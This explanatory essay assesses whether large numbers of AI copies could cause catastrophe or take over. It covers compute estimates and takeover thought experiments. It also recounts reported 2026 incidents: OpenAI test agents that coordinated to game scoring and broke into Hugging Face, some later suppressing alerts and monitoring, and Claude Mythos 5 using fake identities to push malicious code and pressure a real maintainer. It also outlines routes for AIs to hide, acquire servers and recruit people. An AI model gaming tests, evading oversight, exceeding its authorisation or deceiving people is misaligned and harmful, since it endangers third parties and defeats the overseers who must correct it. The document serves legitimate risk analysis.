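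A reader's detailed critique of Karnofsky's scenario for 2036 raises the same problem. The critic asks what the manager of a trading company would do with a million new employees. A million drones watching a city might be fairly easy to organise, but even 1,000 office workers need job descriptions, an order for their tasks and a way to avoid undoing each other's work. The critic also suggests some solutions: scientific research may be easy to divide, companies would have years to adapt to weaker AIs first, and more capable AIs could supervise the others. AI managers would also read much faster than the person in my example of the reports, so coordination is probably easier for AIs than for people.

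There is some evidence from OpenAI's research, where agents now do much of the work. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August 2026, as their use of agents grew. But they also had much more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed. eWeek points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent running time produces 3.1 times as much science.

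### Corporations and the Manhattan Project

Large groups of intelligent workers with a common goal already exist. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) takes the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's existence and applies it to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from what is good for people, and they can do things far beyond any individual's ability. By the same reasoning, we would expect them to take control of the future from humanity. They do cause real problems, but few people consider them a threat to humanity's existence, so the argument must depend on some difference between corporations and AIs.

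Grace suggests three possible differences: corporations may be safe because they are made of people, are not intelligent enough, or do not act coherently enough. The first seems most important to me. A company that ordered its staff to attack a hospital would lose many of them, and some would call the police. Copies of an AI might refuse too, but if one copy is willing, the others probably are as well. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate against humanity.

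The comparison with corporations is a good reason not to conclude from the number of copies alone that they could control the world. It is less relevant to whether they could cause a catastrophe, since whoever released NotPetya did not need millions of workers.

Grace also doubts that one brilliant AI could do much by itself. About 100,000 people spent several years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and it still took years after the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined. People owe most of their power to knowledge and tools that others have built up, so we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to invent better weapons than a whole society can.

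This objection is much weaker against Karnofsky, whose AIs could staff 3,000 Manhattan Projects. Grace accepts that AIs that together are more capable than many people might make great progress. The outcome then depends on how much thinking AIs do in total and how much of it serves the harmful aim. All the world's AIs probably could not take over if together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they matched a million human civilisations. Grace considers the true amount an open empirical question. The figures for 2025 and 2026 suggest that the total is already large, but most of that thinking goes into work that customers pay for.

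The critic of the 2036 scenario also notes that turning a design into a product takes prototypes, trials, regulators' approval and buyers, and that hundreds of millions of designers could not speed this up much. The critic expects that rivals would catch up with the first company to build a human-level AI within six months to two years, and that the United States and China would treat the race as a matter of national survival. Governments might then use the AIs for weapons and surveillance rather than general science. The critic still finds an AI takeover plausible, and thinks that Karnofsky's conclusion does not require hundreds of millions of copies.

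If an attacker can run a million copies, a large software company can probably run as many to look for the same flaws, so numbers alone would give the attacker no advantage. Karnofsky replies that a balance between companies does not help if the AIs on every side would rather cooperate with each other than with people. That is possible, but it is a much stronger assumption than one company losing control of one model.

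### Copies need servers

Both calculations count copies running in the owner's data centres. The owner can stop them, and so can a government that finds out where they are. This matters most for a plan that needs hundreds of millions of copies for a year, because that much hardware and its electricity supply would be hard to hide.

A smaller plan needs much less computing power. Based on Epoch AI's figures, one H100 produced about 40 million tokens a day, enough to do the work of 5 to 50 people on software tasks that GPT-5 could do. If somebody switched off 99% of OpenAI's 480,000 chips, the remaining 4,800 could still do the work of roughly 24,000 to 240,000 people on such tasks, provided they still held the model and had a network connection.

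Karnofsky describes several ways AIs could keep some servers running. They could use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent servers for them, or keep using a company's machines while appearing to do their normal work. Even if people had deliberately kept the number of AIs small, one copy might break into enough servers to start a few more copies, then earn money to rent more servers. The critic adds that governments in an AI race might build guarded research sites with their own power supplies, which would be just as hard to shut down if the AIs inside turned hostile.

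Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing is outside the leading companies, so there is plenty of hardware to rent or steal. But renting a thousand chips takes money and an account, and if the AIs steal computing time instead, the owner may notice the missing capacity or a higher bill. A group of AIs that has to stay hidden would therefore be far smaller than one running openly in its developer's data centres.

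### How good each worker is

The AIs Karnofsky describes can do anything a person can do remotely. Current models cannot yet do all of that reliably, but they are improving fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March.

The average combines tasks with very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Researchers also chose which tasks to give agents, and presumably kept for themselves many that they expected an agent to get wrong. On longer tasks, of four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over the previous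 six months needed a person to step in at least once, according to eWeek.

The amount OpenAI spends on agents is another sign that tokens are a poor measure of work. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At GPT-5's price of about $10 per million output tokens, that would buy 240 million tokens, as many as a person thinks in 1,000 eight-hour days. Newer models may cost more, and part of the bill is for reading input. But even a tenth as many tokens would equal 100 days of thought, and nobody at OpenAI reports that each researcher gets that much extra research done every day.

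This is one employer with demanding standards, and a score of 82% may be good enough for many remote jobs. But the models' weaknesses are a serious problem for the scenario of 300 million workers. A group that settles for its first idea and cannot tell which findings matter would waste much of its effort, and adding more copies of the same model would not correct its judgement.

The share of copies that are useful depends on the task, so multiplying the number of copies by 46% would not give the real workforce. Nearly all of the copies are useful on tasks the model can do, and none are on tasks beyond it. On tasks the model can do only some of the time, much depends on whether the copies can tell when they have failed. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 46% chance of success. With one attempt at each step, the copies would complete the plan about once in 2,400 tries. If they can check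 every result and make three independent attempts at each step, the chance of completing the plan rises to 18%.

This approach suits breaking into computers, because the attacker can often test an exploit on a private copy of the software. It works less well for seeking people's help, because a clumsy first message may put a potential helper on guard. Three hundred million copies of a current model would therefore probably be more dangerous as hackers than as planners of a long campaign that depends on people.

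Each copy is also getting better. METR found in November that public models' abilities useful for AI research were advancing fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The number of copies a company can run depends on chips that take years to manufacture and install, but the company can run a better model on the chips it already has.

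## Copies working together: the attack on Hugging Face

An attack in July 2026 provides the best evidence so far on whether copies of a model would help one another or get in each other's way, which calculations of how many copies could run do not settle. Hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and had meant to keep apart, worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person chose Hugging Face as the target, whereas people had chosen the targets in the espionage campaign of 2025. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

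*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### An impossible test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task names a program and a flaw in it, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's makers unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw is useless to an attacker. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved.

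OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest, as far as the investigators could tell, were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

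Warning signs had appeared before the attack. In May, an agent in a training run left a note asking any other agent that found a missing file to upload it, and other agents began to leave notes too. In late June, agents took control of an internal service that they all used to install software. A security alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to discover this activity, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI replaced the service, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

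### From 8 to 13 July

By 8 July, tens of thousands of agents were working on the test. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but the isolation failed. That evening, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 got stuck on an impossible task and posted a request for ideas that other agents could read. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had ever solved.

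Within hours the agents found a shortcut to the hidden data for any task. But they assumed the scoring program would check how they got the data and fail any agent that had used the shortcut. Over the next two days, the group put much of its work into finding out how the scoring worked and how to fool it.

On the morning of 9 July, a new agent joined the board with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 gave this successor its notes, and the successor began to assign work.

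On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and it shared them with the group. The agents were looking for records of other models' attempts at ExploitGym, which might reveal how the scoring worked.

Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal private data. A second agent confirmed the result, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in. At about 16:00 UTC, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on one of the company's servers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of those active on the board during the attack.

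At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended these agents' runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face thought the agents had come to steal the test's solutions, according to its technical summary, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). But the company had only logs of the agents' actions. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that learning about the scoring was the stronger motive. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks could not be solved as intended.

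### How the agents organised themselves

PHASEONE10841's successor did more than any other agent to organise the group before the attack. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to the successor. The successor wrote that the group could form a "broad coalition" but that there were "too many duplicate efforts".

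Some agents with the same task formed teams. During the attack, agents specialised in different parts of the work, and JAN183411 and another agent, LILY, assigned newcomers to those parts.

The group also developed rules for sharing things. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO to stop a plan. In one case, the agent in charge of a shared file had gone quiet and the file had disappeared. A teammate had a spare copy, but only the agent in charge was supposed to write to that location. The teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, received no veto and put the copy in place. The agent in charge thanked the teammate when it came back.

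Useful conventions spread among the agents without anyone imposing them. On 9 July an agent set up a mailbox for messages addressed to it, but no other agent ever used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently independently, set up its own because the main board had become too crowded. Others eventually did the same, and by the end of 13 July agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes. That day, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had written them.

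Some agents risked their own results for the group. When an experiment was likely to ruin the score of the agent that ran it, recruiters looked for agents that had little computing budget left or seemed certain to fail anyway. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent seems to have gone ahead. But the agent that had first proposed a series of these experiments called off its own minutes before submitting its answer, because the risk to its score seemed too high.

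### What the group achieved and what it wasted

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. One reason is that some experiments ended the run of the agent that tried them, so only other agents could learn from the result. For example, when one agent tried something that might crash its own environment and never reported back, the others warned everyone not to repeat it.

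This is good evidence that many copies can do more than one copy. It is weaker evidence that they can do more than people, because cooperation partly made up for a limit that people do not have. A hacker whose computer crashes can start another one and still remember what went wrong.

The cooperation also failed quite often. Agents duplicated each other's work despite the successor's efforts. One agent posted a HOLD but found that another had still overwritten its files. Another announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Several agents confidently announced patterns in a series of unexplained restarts, but more data soon proved them wrong.

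The group's largest mistake was trying to fool a scoring check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had never built. The agents had inferred the check from the paper that describes the test. They could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers from their shortcut. Instead, hundreds of them spent days on research, and broke into another company, to get round the check. We would expect this if copies of a model share blind spots, though a team of people who had all read the same paper might have made the same mistake.

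Losing its coordinators on 12 July slowed the group but did not stop it. Agents still running got into more of Hugging Face's systems that day and the next. It is hard to say how much of the slowdown came from losing the coordinators, because many ordinary members stopped at the same time and the attack had produced little that helped with the scoring. The group's written notes remained after its members stopped. A later set of agents found the board after 13 July and adopted the practice of signing messages.

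All these findings depend on the work of three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and could read only a small part themselves. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the analysis. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was, and say they cannot rule out deliberate deception. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries that the original agents had made as small tests.

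The investigators could not question the research model, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. The broad outline is fairly reliable, since OpenAI and Hugging Face give much the same account from their own records. The detailed claims about how well the agents cooperated are less certain.

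### Could people have worked as fast?

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. That is nearly 108 hours, so the average was

17,600 / 108 ≈ 163 actions an hour

or one every 22 seconds. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, only about two and a half of those four and a half days were spent inside Hugging Face's systems. The earlier actions were mostly preparation. The daily counts in the table come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and the hourly rates follow from them.

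| Day in July 2026 | Recovered actions | Average per hour | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 176 | Getting out of the test environment and setting up a base outside it |
| 10 | 1,135 | 47 | Looking for a way in |
| 11 | 7,677 | 320 | Breaking in and spreading |
| 12 | 3,892 | 162 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 (until 14:14) | 1,130 | 79 | Copying data out and trying to keep access |

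Suppose a skilled hacker manages 20 actions an hour, including time to read the results and decide what to do next. The whole attack would then take one person 880 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. Matching the attack's average rate would take eight people working around the clock, or about 25 in three shifts. Matching Saturday's rate would take nearly 50.

A smaller team might be enough. Hugging Face sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters. If each cluster was roughly one decision followed by a few routine commands, the agents made about 58 decisions an hour. If each person made 20 decisions an hour, nine people working in three shifts could keep up on average. People can also use ordinary scripts to send commands far faster than they can type. So one person couldn't have kept up, but a well-organised team probably could have, and a state's hacking unit certainly could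 have.

Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, but that together they gradually opened a path. Hugging Face thinks that AI agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster. A team of nine could send as many commands but might not think of as many different things to try. It also could not find hundreds of skilled helpers on a Saturday morning, brief them and put them to work within hours. OpenAI had already started all of these agents, which needed no pay and very little persuasion.

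If about 700 agents carried out 17,600 actions, they took an average of about 25 each. The logs are surely incomplete, but many of the agents probably added little.

### The damage and the response

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for several internal services. On the last day they also changed a private repository, but the change never reached any software that Hugging Face released.

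But the harm was small, far below 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any public model or dataset. According to Fortune, whenever an agent sent the cloud system a potentially destructive command, the agent used a setting that only simulates the result.

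The damage was small mainly because the agents were looking for information about a test. An attacker with the same access who wanted to do harm could have deleted data, or tried to slip malicious code into software that other companies install, as the makers of NotPetya did. Nobody knows how far such an attempt would have got before someone noticed.

AI helped Hugging Face find and understand the attack. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model sorts its security alerts, and that a pattern in those alerts exposed the break-in. AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but they refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

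These tools did not stop the attack at its height, and most of the agents' work was over by the time Hugging Face shut them out. The sudden end of so many runs on 12 July probably did more than the tools to limit the attack, though nobody seems to have intended it as a defence. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI took longer to realise what had happened. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. It linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, a day after an alert about its internal systems. By then, agents had also gained administrator control of some of OpenAI's research computers. Some of these agents were copies of a different model and had found keys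 and code that the earlier agents left behind. Being able to shut down its agents is of little use to a company that does not know they are carrying out an attack.

### More than halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, judged that the incident was more than halfway from a typical case of the cheating publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In such a case, a single agent edited its tests or opened a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on ambitious plans to deceive the scoring program.

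Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a hidden group of copies inside an AI company. The group might disable the systems meant to detect it and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the company and its later models. By then, governments and armies might depend on those models. Cotra expects agents to be capable of setting up the hidden group by about February 2027, but does not predict a takeover by that date.

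"More than halfway" is a judgement about how alarming the behaviour was, since there is no scale for measuring it. The rest also looks harder. The agents in July were pursuing a good score on a test that would soon be over, and made little effort to hide from people. A takeover would need a group that keeps a shared aim and stays hidden for months. But OpenAI took more than a week to notice the July agents, so Cotra's first step does not seem far-fetched.

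OpenAI's account is more reassuring. It describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages from other agents that drew it away from its task. The models its customers use run with instructions and checks that the test left out. In early experiments, adding the instructions and software from its commercial products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. OpenAI also found that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

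Even after a hundredfold reduction, many agents could still misbehave if enough are running. If 1,200 agents would misbehave in some setting without the safeguards, about 12 would misbehave with them. A company that ran 100 times as many agents would again have about 1,200 misbehaving, although those agents would still have to find one another. Companies also have to train and test models before release, often without all the safeguards.

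Calling the behavior an "outlier" is also generous, because it had been building up for two months. OpenAI's own review found that during one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly shared information they were not supposed to. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in unintended ways.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar point when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), and counted it as one of 80 known incidents, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards they needed, and that this makes the company a public nuisance under state law. Bonta wants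 a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices, as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

These are allegations, and OpenAI replies that it has investigated openly, strengthened its safeguards and been singled out for a problem that every major AI company has found. If every major company has found it, the problem is unlikely to be a rare accident of one test. The suit also cites an OpenAI disclosure from October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, which is close to the second step in Cotra's scenario.

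The test conditions matter much more for how often AI agents would do something like this on their own than for what they are able to do, because turning off the safeguards did not give the models any new skills. A criminal with a stolen or open-weight model of similar ability could remove the safeguards on purpose and choose a more harmful goal than a good test score. OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately build more sophisticated groups of agents than this one.

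## A thought experiment: a hostile AI without superhuman inventions

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a good test score. In *Set Sail For Fail?*, a 2022 essay on the site Nintil, José Luis Ricón asks what an AI could do if its goal were to make Earth uninhabitable.

Ricón wrote the essay because well-known stories of AI takeover depend on inventions that many readers find absurd. In one story, the AI gets a stranger to assemble the first self-copying nanomachines from mail-order proteins. In another, it finds a pattern of buzzes that hypnotises anyone who hears it. Readers who reject these inventions often reject the danger too, so Ricón considered how dangerous an AI would be without them.

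### What the AI can and cannot do

Ricón's AI cannot build nanotechnology that does more than living cells already do. It makes no radical scientific discoveries, so today's engineers would recognise any weapon it designed. It can improve itself a little but cannot become far smarter. It manipulates people no better than the most skilled human con artist. Ricón assumes that somebody will build such a system, that research on making it safe will have failed, and that its goal is harmful. The essay therefore explores only what a hostile AI could do and gives no reason to expect one.

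The AI still thinks faster than people, remembers all public data and plans better. It can do any mental task that some living person can do, about 100 times faster. It would be dangerous even if it were bad at some tasks, such as writing poetry. Ricón compares it to a company the size of Google whose employees can read one another's minds, forget nothing and think 100 times faster than normal. Ricón thinks this company could threaten humanity's existence "if allowed enough time". That condition matters a lot because the company's opponents would have the same time to respond.

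The AI's surroundings matter as much as its abilities. The same machine could do nothing significant in the middle of the Amazon jungle, and little in 17th-century London. It is dangerous in a society where almost anyone can rent computing power and people know one another largely through screens. In such a society, an AI with a generated face and voice can pass for a person.

Planning is the hardest of the three advantages to measure, and most of the scenarios depend on it. Ricón notes that no amount of intelligence helps to predict a fair coin, and doubts that an AI could start a civil war through a chain of odd coincidences, as one writer had imagined. Hitler was a gifted orator, but his message appealed to a country that was already angry, and no orator could have persuaded it that nothing mattered except making paperclips. Better planning therefore means preparing quickly for many possibilities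 rather than foreseeing how a whole society will react.

The blogger Curtis Yarvin used similar reasoning to dismiss the danger. He imagined a supervillain advised by a superintelligent AI locked in a box, and argued that no advice would be good enough to let the villain take over the world, since even Jeff Bezos could not turn his fortune into that much political power. Ricón replies that a villain who follows advice still works at human speed and has to coordinate other people, whereas an AI can carry out its own plan. This reply works for the parts of a plan that happen on computers, but the AI also has to coordinate people for the other parts.

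### The scenarios

The AI in the Nintil essay would first have to get money online to hire people and rent equipment. In 2021 hackers got ransoms of $11 million from a meat company and $5 million from the operator of an American pipeline. The founder of one cryptocurrency project stayed anonymous even while the project was worth more than a billion dollars. An AI could run many such schemes at once, but all of them would be schemes that people have already carried out.

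In one of Ricón's scenarios, an AI hacks into a department store's systems. It recognises one of the customers as a key person in the American nuclear chain of command, whereas an ordinary hacker would look for card numbers. The AI would then work out when that person shops there and arrange for somebody to steal their phone. Hackers, thieves and spies have managed each of these steps. The AI uses its memory to recognise the name and its planning ability to exploit it. But stealing a phone is far from controlling a nuclear weapon, and Ricón does not describe the steps in between.

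In another scenario, the AI finds out where a country's senior officers live and attacks them all at once with drones. A patient person could do the same research more slowly. The attack also requires drones, explosives and people to put them in place, and the AI's speed and memory don't provide these.

A third plan is to hide malicious code in military equipment during manufacture. Hackers have broken into defence contractors before, so the harder part would be getting the altered equipment through testing. Carl Shulman, who reviewed a draft, pointed out that armies may put specialised AI systems in control of much of their equipment long before anyone builds a general one. A hostile AI could then take over machines that already move and shoot, without having to persuade anyone.

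In the most ambitious scenario, the AI registers a front company under a stolen identity. It hires a chief of staff, who never meets the supposed founder, a brilliant recluse with an inheritance. The staff build robots. The AI invents colleagues on the company's chat system to make the company look larger, so nobody wonders how so few people get so much done. Eventually the robots run the factory, and the AI opens more factories in other countries.

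Fraudsters already set up sham companies, and plenty of people work for employers they have never met. But nobody has built a factory like this one, and Ricón is unsure that anyone could develop good robots without trial and error and experts on site. Real employees might also tell their friends about the company's astonishing progress. The AI's speed would help much more with design and paperwork than with physical construction.

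Ricón also considers a deliberately released disease. The AI would have to hire someone experienced in molecular biology, because the work is finicky. It would also be attacking the people it still depended on, so Ricón expects it to threaten a release before carrying one out. But a believable threat would reveal that the AI existed. As with the repair crews in Lee's argument, dependence on people restrains only an AI that wants to survive.

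### One system or millions of copies?

In an appendix, Ricón argues that Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies is far too high because it counts arithmetic and ignores memory. Ricón's example is GPT-3, which OpenAI reportedly trained on 1,024 chips with up to 32 gigabytes of memory each. Those chips could do enough arithmetic to keep about 125,000 copies writing. But GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes, so the number of sets the chips could hold is only

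1,024 × 32 / 350 ≈ 94

Ricón allows for perhaps 100 times as many after improvements in efficiency, which is still nowhere near hundreds of millions.

Memory limits the number of copies much less than this calculation suggests, because one set of parameters can serve many conversations at once. In 2025, each of OpenAI's chips generated, on average, as much text as 55 people thinking without a break.

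Ricón doesn't think the number matters much, since one system with enough speed, memory and planning ability would be dangerous on its own. The size of the model matters more if the AI has to escape. A large model cannot run on an ordinary home computer, so Ricón expected a runaway AI to need a big data centre, and in 2022 he thought these were fairly secure. Shulman answered that an intruder could use a large share of a data centre's computing power without its owners noticing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of some of the company's own research computers, which supports Shulman's view.

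### Acting through people and machines

Ricón concedes that without nanotechnology, the AI needs either people's cooperation or a good number of robots. The psychologist Steven Pinker had gone further, calling an AI without human cooperation "an impotent brain in a vat". Ricón answers this kind of objection by arguing that cooperation is not hard to get, because the AI only has to bribe or convince one person, who can then hire others.

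Some people would work for the AI just for the money. In the novel *Daemon*, which Ricón uses as a model, a computer program posts tasks that strangers carry out for rewards. If each task looks harmless, the people who accept them don't need to know about the plan. Others might know what they were doing and believe in it. Ricón mentions QAnon, a large political movement that grew out of anonymous posts, but thinks nobody could have predicted its success, so an AI could not count on starting another.

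Asking more people brings in more helpers, but it also makes exposure more likely. If each person the AI approaches independently has a chance r of reporting it, then the chance that none of n people reports it is

P = (1 − r)^n

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in every 100 people the AI approaches agrees to help and one in 200 goes to the police. After 100 approaches, the AI can expect one helper and has a 61% chance that nobody has reported it. After 1,000, it can expect ten helpers, but that chance falls below 1%. Police might ignore a single strange report or fail to connect it with others. Still, scaling up recruitment is riskier for the AI than scaling up a search for software flaws.

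Wherever internet-connected machines can do the job, they are more useful to a hostile AI than people, who might report it. The defence is to keep dangerous equipment off the internet. The controls of nuclear power stations are generally offline, though Stuxnet got into an isolated plant on a USB stick that somebody plugged in. Ricón found no case of a computer taking over a disconnected one without this kind of help, and offered $1,000 to anyone who could show it was possible. An AI would therefore need a person's help to reach isolated equipment.

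### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In July 2026, a real model tried to get what it needed from strangers during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI had asked several models to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data, and had given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

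Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the worst run. The instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended way in. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test was contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It decided to plant malicious code in a GitHub project whose developers had nothing to do with the test, expecting the machine to download it.

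Mythos 5 got around GitHub's sign-up checks, submitted the malicious code and emailed the project's maintainers, posing as a human user. In a secure environment, an outside developer ran other code that Mythos 5 had uploaded and warned the maintainers about it. Mythos 5 responded by creating a second false identity to vouch for its work. When a reviewer pointed out problems, it called them an "honest mistake" and pretended to correct them while trying to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It was still pressing the maintainers to accept the code when it ran out of tokens, but they never did.

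UK AISI found no resulting harm, but warns that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant. Another agent left public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and telling them which accounts to reuse. Later agents found these and used them.

People have carried out the same kind of fraud with much more skill. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent about two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed its maintainer to share control. In 2024 Jia Tan's back door reached test versions of Linux before an engineer found it by investigating slightly slower logins. Mythos 5 was less patient, and it kept pushing after an outsider had exposed it. It was a far less capable con artist than Ricón's assumptions allow, but its attempt took few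 resources, and nobody had asked it to try.

Another AI agent also put pressure on a stranger. According to Anthropic, a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected the agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure them into accepting it.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run for UK AISI in a simulation without internet access to find out whether Mythos 5 would have stopped had it known the people were real. On a long task, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer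 was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay when the summary included all 16 statements. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 replays. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually needed only about four of the statements to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) points out that the researchers asked these questions separately, so Mythos 5 did not admit the harm and then continue the attack in the same run.

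Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing the maintainer was not real. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many real programmers use Claude and keep such a file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of bad reason, all of which favoured continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues think this is probably "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish its task. They suspect that training rewarded this habit, but they lack the information about Mythos 5's training needed to check.

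Anthropic ran its own replays, which Bot Mutiny also summarises. When the replays began early in the run, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time. After Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed, the figure fell to 13%. When the replays began in the middle of the attack or later, Mythos 5 stopped by itself only 2% of the time, and 5% with evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests something like momentum as an explanation. UK AISI's result fits this explanation, because its replays began when Mythos 5 was already about to submit the code. A warning seems to help before the model has settled on an attack and to do very little afterwards.

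Anthropic called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen a model do this to real people, in earlier incidents or in its own tests. It also said the safeguards on Fable 5, a model it offers to the public, would have flagged the behaviour at once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that UK AISI stopped routinely allowing internet access in its cyber tests after the test.

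Anthropic's newer models attack less often than Mythos 5, but the reason is unclear. Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% or less for the three newest Claude models. The rate rose across OpenAI's models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The last figure is hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped its newer models, according to XenoSpectrum, whereas UK AISI thinks they may simply have realised more often that they were being tested.

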